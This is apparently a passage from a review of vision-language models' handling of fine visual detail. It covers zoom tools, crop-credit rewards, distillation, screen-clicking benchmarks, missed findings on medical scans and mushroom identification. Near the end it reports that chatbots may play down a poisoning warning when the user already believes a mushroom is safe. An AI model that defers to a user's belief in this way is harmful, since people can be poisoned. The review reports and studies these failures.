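| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

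What the crops showed made no difference for DeepEyes. Its high V* score is often cited as evidence for zooming, but the same model reaches that score without zooming. Mini-o3 clearly used its crops. Its written reasoning often described a crop as not matching the request, and it kept requesting new ones until it ran out of attempts on 85% of the questions. Some of its collapse in accuracy therefore comes from never giving an answer. Forcing an answer at the limit partly restored accuracy, but it stayed well below the score with real crops.

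Even in models that use their crops, the benefit comes from a minority of answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues classified 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts on V* as effective zooming, and these account for essentially all of its 6.9-point gain. In most of the others, the model was already confident before it zoomed, or the crop did not affect its choice.

Peng and colleagues judge each crop separately. They stop the model just before it receives the crop and compare the probability p that it gives to the right answer in three situations:

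need = p(after the real crop) − p(answering at once)

use = p(after the real crop) − average p(after random crops of the same size)

A crop passes only if both values exceed a small threshold. On V*, 87% of DeepEyes's crops failed, as did 68% of Pixel Reasoner's and 41% of Mini-o3's. These rates somewhat overstate failure in long searches, because a crop that narrows the search without yet showing the target counts as a failure, even though a later crop may depend on it.

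### Paying only for useful crops

Peng and colleagues then built both tests into a reward called CounterCredit. A correct answer earns 1 point. Crops that pass both tests earn a bonus of up to 0.7 points in total, with a 0.05-point deduction for each crop that fails either test. With at most six crops per question, the deductions cannot exceed 0.3, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

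Two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were trained from the same starting point, with the same questions and the same amount of training. The table shows the effect of the reward.

| Result | Reward for the answer only | CounterCredit |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 73.9% | 80.2% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Crops per V* question | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| V* crops that failed the test | 82.1% | 31.4% |

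The last row is weak evidence because the training rewarded the model for passing that test. A separate check on V* is more convincing. Just before the first crop arrived, CounterCredit's accuracy was within about three points of that of the copy rewarded only for its answers. Seeing the real crop then raised CounterCredit's accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered the other copy's by 1.1. The advantage was largest, at 15.8 points, for the smallest third of the targets, where zooming should matter most.

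Ma and colleagues' models, which gained little from the zoom tool, had also been rewarded only for the final answer. Adding a simple bonus for zooming did not help, since it mainly changed how often the models zoomed. The limited benefit seems to come more from rewards that do not distinguish useful crops from useless ones than from any limit of zooming itself.

### Keeping the gain without zooming

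If much of the gain appears without the tool, a model might not need to zoom when it answers. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) zoom in while preparing the training data instead, a method they call region-to-image distillation.

1. A program finds objects and cuts out regions that cover less than a tenth of the image.
2. Large "teacher" models see only the crop. They write questions about its details and answer them several times, and the team keeps a question only if the answers largely agree.
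3. The program returns to the full image and draws a box around the region, so that it is clear which object the question means.
4. A smaller model learns to answer from the full image. When it is tested, there is no box.

After training on 74,000 such questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.1% on V*, 84.4% on HR-Bench 4K and 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K without zooming in. The original model with its official zoom tool scored 90.1%, 82.3% and 78.0%. The trained model was also about ten times as fast as the models that zoom.

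The crops improved the training data. The trained model scored 41.0% on ZoomBench when the teachers wrote 10,000 questions from full images, compared with 52.9% when they wrote questions from crops. Leaving out the drawn boxes lowered the score to 46.3%.

With the full set of questions, training raised the model's ZoomBench accuracy from 37.9% to 58.1% in a single look at the whole image. The trained model still did better, at 73.4%, when it was given a crop of the right region. Training narrowed this gap from 25 points to 15. Accuracy on crops also rose by 10 points, so the model partly learned to answer this kind of question better at any size. ZoomBench's questions were written by the same process as the training data, which probably makes the gain larger than it would be on other benchmarks.

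*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) points out that a visible crop still has a practical advantage because it shows the user which region an answer is based on. This helps only if the model used that region, and DeepEyes often did not.

### How zooming still fails

Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, both with and without the tool. In 271 of them it had not zoomed at all, and in a sample of 100 of these, the researchers judged that it should have done so in 82. In the other 99 cases it had zoomed:

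- 52 crops showed the wrong region.
- 37 showed the evidence clearly, but the model still answered wrongly.
- 10 showed the right region, but the target remained too small or unclear.

Look-alikes often cause models to zoom in on the wrong region. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a question asks about a pink banner and a green trash bin, each a few dozen pixels wide in a photo of 7,680 by 4,388 pixels. Neither is visible in the first view, and the model zooms in on large green scaffolding nets instead. Methods that choose one crop at a time start from the same view and have the same problem, unless they scan the entire picture.

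Proposing all crops at once is also a problem when the model must read one crop to choose the next. To work out where a tram is going, a model may have to read its route number to determine which stop sign to look for. The three-step method cannot add a crop of the sign after reading the number.

Zooming can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang, Peng and colleagues show a V* question that Mini-o3 answers correctly when it responds immediately. When it uses the zoom tool, it crops a series of irrelevant regions and gives a wrong answer or none. *TACO* (2026), another training method, compares the answers before and after a zoom. It rewards a zoom that corrects an error, penalizes one that spoils a correct answer, and gives a score of zero if nothing changes. Peng and colleagues trained a model with this type of reward, and it scored 85.1% on V*, between the two copies in the table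 above. This type of reward does not separate the effect of the picture from that of the extra reasoning.

A clear view of an object often isn't enough for a model to tell similar categories apart. ZoomBench includes questions about identifying things such as species, brands and landmarks. Before distillation, giving Qwen3-VL-8B a crop of the right region raised its accuracy on these questions from 43.3% to 68.3%, but it still got almost a third of them wrong.

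The slowdown from zooming in is hard to state as a single number. On HR-Bench 4K, Wang, Liu and colleagues report 5.1 seconds per question for DeepEyes and 2.8 for their own method, compared with 0.8 for an open model that processes the image only once. Peng and colleagues measured 14.9 seconds for DeepEyes on the same benchmark, so hardware and software matter as much as the method.

### Zooming in commercial models

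OpenAI's o3 popularized this approach in 2025, and the commercial entries on WaldoBench from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google zoom automatically. But the detailed tests above cover only open models. Wang, Peng and colleagues note that researchers cannot see the answer probabilities of o3 and o4-mini or replace a crop during reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether commercial models also request crops that they do not use.

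Shi and colleagues' tests on architectural drawings showed that the benefit of a zoom tool varies between models. A developer who supplies the tool can run part of the audit on any model by comparing its answers with the tool, without it, and with random crops in place of the ones the model selected.

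## Evidence from screens, medicine and species identification

Researchers have also studied both errors in three practical uses: clicking on targets in professional software, reading medical scans, and identifying plants and mushrooms. The images come from real work, and an error can delete a file or poison someone. But researchers cannot choose the size of an icon or a lesion, as they could in a controlled experiment, and they rarely know which screenshots, scans or species were in a model's training data. These results are therefore better evidence of where models fail than of why they fail.

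### Small icons on screens

A model that operates a computer receives a screenshot and an instruction, and answers with the point to click. For *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked experienced users of professional programs to record such tasks during their normal work. The benchmark has 1,581 tasks, each with its own full-screen image.

The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, close to Waldo's share of his pictures. By the token-span formula, a square target of that size is √(0.0007 × N) tokens wide if the image uses its full budget of N tokens. That is about 1.0 token with the 1,568-token limit of older Claude models and 1.8 with the newer limit of 4,784.

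The table combines results from Li, Meng and colleagues; *Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025); OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*; and *MHVF* (2026), which lists published scores.

| Model | Score reported | Zoom | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | no | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | January 2025 | no | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o proposing where to look | January 2025 | yes | 48.1% |
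| Qwen3-VL-32B | December 2025 | no | 54.0% |
| UI-Venus-72B with ZoomClick | December 2025 | yes | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with cropping | 2026 | yes | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | no | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | no | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no | 92.7% |

In under two years, the best score without zooming rose from 18.9% to 92.7%. GPT-4o's near-zero score may reflect trouble with coordinates more than poor vision. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on its clicking tasks because the model answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in the requested pixels. Converting the answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%.

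Icons remain harder than text. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports 93.2% for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro. Averaging its separate scores for each type of software, weighted by the number of tasks, gives 96% for targets with a text label and 88% for icons without one. Icons make up 38% of the tasks but about two-thirds of the errors. Some icons may be smaller than the labels, but identifying an unlabelled icon also requires knowing what it stands for, and mistaking one tool's icon for another's is a form of category confusion.

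Very thin targets also cause errors. On PointerBench's spreadsheet tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.6% overall but only 78.1% on the handles for resizing rows. In text documents, it scored 90.2% on words and 70.4% on single characters. The screenshots measure 1,024 by 768 pixels, so current services don't need to shrink them. Some of these errors may come from imprecise pointing, since a model can see the line between two rows and still miss a strip one to three pixels wide.

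### When a tight crop misleads

Jiang and colleagues' method, ZoomClick, needs no training.

1. The model points to the target in the whole screenshot and in each of its four quarters. If the point from one quarter lies close to the point from the whole screen, the search starts there. Otherwise, it starts from the whole-screen point.
2. A program crops the original around that point, halving the width and height, and the model points again.
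3. The program repeats this until it reaches a set number of rounds or a minimum crop size.

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent without and with ZoomClick.

| Model | Text | Icons | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.6 → 86.5 | 24.0 → 48.8 | 54.0 → 72.1 |
| UI-Venus-7B | 66.3 → 81.6 | 24.5 → 39.9 | 50.3 → 65.7 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 76.6 → 86.4 | 36.8 → 51.5 | 61.4 → 73.1 |

Zooming helped with both text and icons, but icons still trailed text by 35 to 42 points. A model can see an unfamiliar symbol up close and still not know what it means. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents another method of focused views, which raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in engineering software from 14.1% to 40.6%, but the model still missed most of them.

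Cropping can also remove context the model needs. Many programs repeat similar icons in several panels, and the panel's title or the neighbouring buttons show which one the instruction means. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the minimum crop size. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.2% with no minimum and 72.3% with a minimum of 1,024 pixels a side, a gain of about 112 tasks. UI-Venus-7B, a model specialised in screens, scored highest with a minimum of 384 pixels (65.7%) and fell to 62.9% at 896. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models rely on the surroundings, while specialised ones have learned to recognize icons in small crops.

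They also sorted the tasks by how UI-Venus-72B's answers changed over four rounds of zooming, and separated out those where the model found the target and then lost it. They describe a steady drop in UI-Venus-7B's score on the harder of these tasks, but their table shows a rise from 18.9% to 35.1% after one zoom and a fall to 29.7% by the last. The percentages fit a group of 37 tasks, so the fall amounts to two tasks. The test of crop sizes is much stronger evidence because it covers the whole benchmark.

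### Findings missed on scans

One of the clearest failures in medicine has little to do with the size of the object, although small lesions on a scan seem likely to cause the same trouble as small icons. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. For 432 of these questions, the X-ray showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of these cases, while MedGemma-4B detected 38%, Lingshu-7B 67%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B only 4%.

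Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The two failing models again detected none of 432, including the 144 largest. If small size were the main cause of the misses, the models should have found some of the largest. A linear probe could also detect pneumothorax from the models' internal features. The probe may have relied partly on related signs, such as the chest drain that many treated patients have, but the result suggests that the models encoded useful evidence and did not report it.

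Detection rates alone can mislead, because a model that reports a pneumothorax on every X-ray misses none. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) therefore measures missed findings and false reports together. The researchers erased lesions from X-rays, ultrasound images, colonoscopy pictures and other scans, and asked nine commercial models whether the finding was present. The models often gave the same answer as before the erasure. Because a model might react to traces of the editing, the researchers also used unedited colonoscopy images of the same patient with and without the finding.

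Models can also give the right diagnosis without having found the lesion. *DrVD-Bench* (2025), a test of each step in a diagnosis, found that many models scored higher on naming the disease than on recognizing the lesion that supports the diagnosis. When asked to detect that a lesion had disappeared from a CT scan, OpenAI's o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both below chance. The researchers suggest that the medical reports used in training usually state the diagnosis but not where the lesion is. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

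Human readers also make errors on scans, and their accuracy varies widely. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three readers got 81%, 74% and 59% of 80 cases right, while the open model Mistral-Small-4-119B got 5%. So whether a model matches human accuracy can depend on which reader it is compared with.

Misnaming a visible finding is a separate error from missing it, and questions about whether a finding is present cannot measure it. FG-BMK's skin questions come closer to measuring it because the model has to choose among related conditions. Errors on these questions seem to come mostly from weak links between features and names, which a larger image would do little to fix.

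### Plants and mushrooms

People who photograph a plant or mushroom usually want a model to name it without a list of options. On the plant questions in *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark built from conversations with agricultural experts, GPT-4.1 named 46 to 49% correctly and GPT-4o 40 to 45%. The scores are ranges because three language models graded the same answers.

Fungi are even harder to identify, at least when the species are rare. For FungiCLEF 2025, a contest with few labelled pictures per species, *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025) reports a score of about 13% for the best Gemini model tested. The team chose its models partly for their low cost, so the result understates what the best models of that year could do. The paper also warns that a model given all the species names in one long list may not consider every name.

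An average score gives every wrong name the same weight, although a few confusions can be fatal. Landais (2026), in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*, warns that the death cap is easily mistaken for edible mushrooms. *Classification of mushrooms based on AWPF-ResNet18* gives another dangerous pair, the edible chanterelle *Cantharellus albovenosus* and the poisonous *Omphalotus olearius*. These two look alike but belong to different genera, so a benchmark that takes its wrong options from the same genus, as FG-BMK does for birds, would never test this pair.

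Mushroom identification can also involve both errors, because a model that misses a small structure may confuse two similar species. *Attention-Enhanced Multi-Scale Feature-Wise Linear Modulation for Fine-Grained Poisonous Mushroom Image Recognition* notes that species may differ only in small structures. Zooming in can help only if the photograph shows those structures. A picture taken from above may show only the cap, and the base of the stem, where a death cap has a telltale sac, may still be in the soil.

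### Doubt and genus-level answers

A model that cannot tell two species apart could say so or name only the genus. The broader answer is much more likely to be right, as InternVL3's scores on birds showed. But the genus may not be enough for someone who wants to eat a mushroom, because *Amanita* includes both the death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom.

The MIRAGE and FungiCLEF scores count correct names and do not measure how often a model expresses doubt. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In Vohra and Xu's tests, Claude models often chose the option that an image lacked detail. But the two models that missed every pneumothorax were highly confident, so a confident tone is a poor reason to trust an identification.

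*DeepTaxon* (2026) argues that a language model cannot memorize the fine details of tens of thousands of species or reliably produce their Latin names. Its program instead retrieves labelled reference photographs, and the model compares them with the new picture. The model then either names a species or signals that the specimen probably belongs to none in the collection. This signal does not guarantee that the model will tell apart two similar species that are both in the collection.

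### Poisonings linked to AI identification

Few poisonings have a documented link to an AI answer. The most detailed case is from Wuhan, China, where a family of three ate wild mushrooms that looked like an edible kind after an AI tool identified them as non-toxic, according to Sina's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇* (2026). All three went to hospital, and the nine-year-old son needed eight days of emergency treatment. In August, Sina's *被AI识别无毒仍住院* (2026) reported that a man in Zhuji fell seriously ill after an AI tool classified his mushrooms as safe.

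The reports on the Wuhan family do not name the product, which may have been a chatbot or a specialised recognition app without a language model. The case is therefore weak evidence about vision-language models. 3DM's *AI时代的红利* (2026) describes a risk specific to chatbots, which may play down a warning when the user already seems to believe the mushroom is safe. Yu and colleagues' experiment with false hints about bird species makes this risk plausible.

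In France, the health agency ANSES counted 700 mushroom poisonings between September and 21 October 2026, according to Landais. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports 211 cases in the region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October alone and blames AI for the surge. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, says only that poison specialists suspect AI is a cause. The totals cover all poisonings, whether or not anyone used an app, and a good mushroom season would also raise them.

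More than 2,100 people in China fell ill from mushrooms in 2025, according to *China records spike in mushroom poisoning cases* (Whitworth, 2026). Cases were at a six-year high but deaths were at a six-year low, which makes the rising total hard to interpret. To estimate AI's role, poison centres would have to ask each patient which tool they used, keep the photograph and the tool's answer, and have an expert identify the mushroom. The case for caution does not depend on that estimate. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, judges recognition apps too inaccurate for deciding what is safe to eat, and warns that a reassuring answer can also delay treatment.
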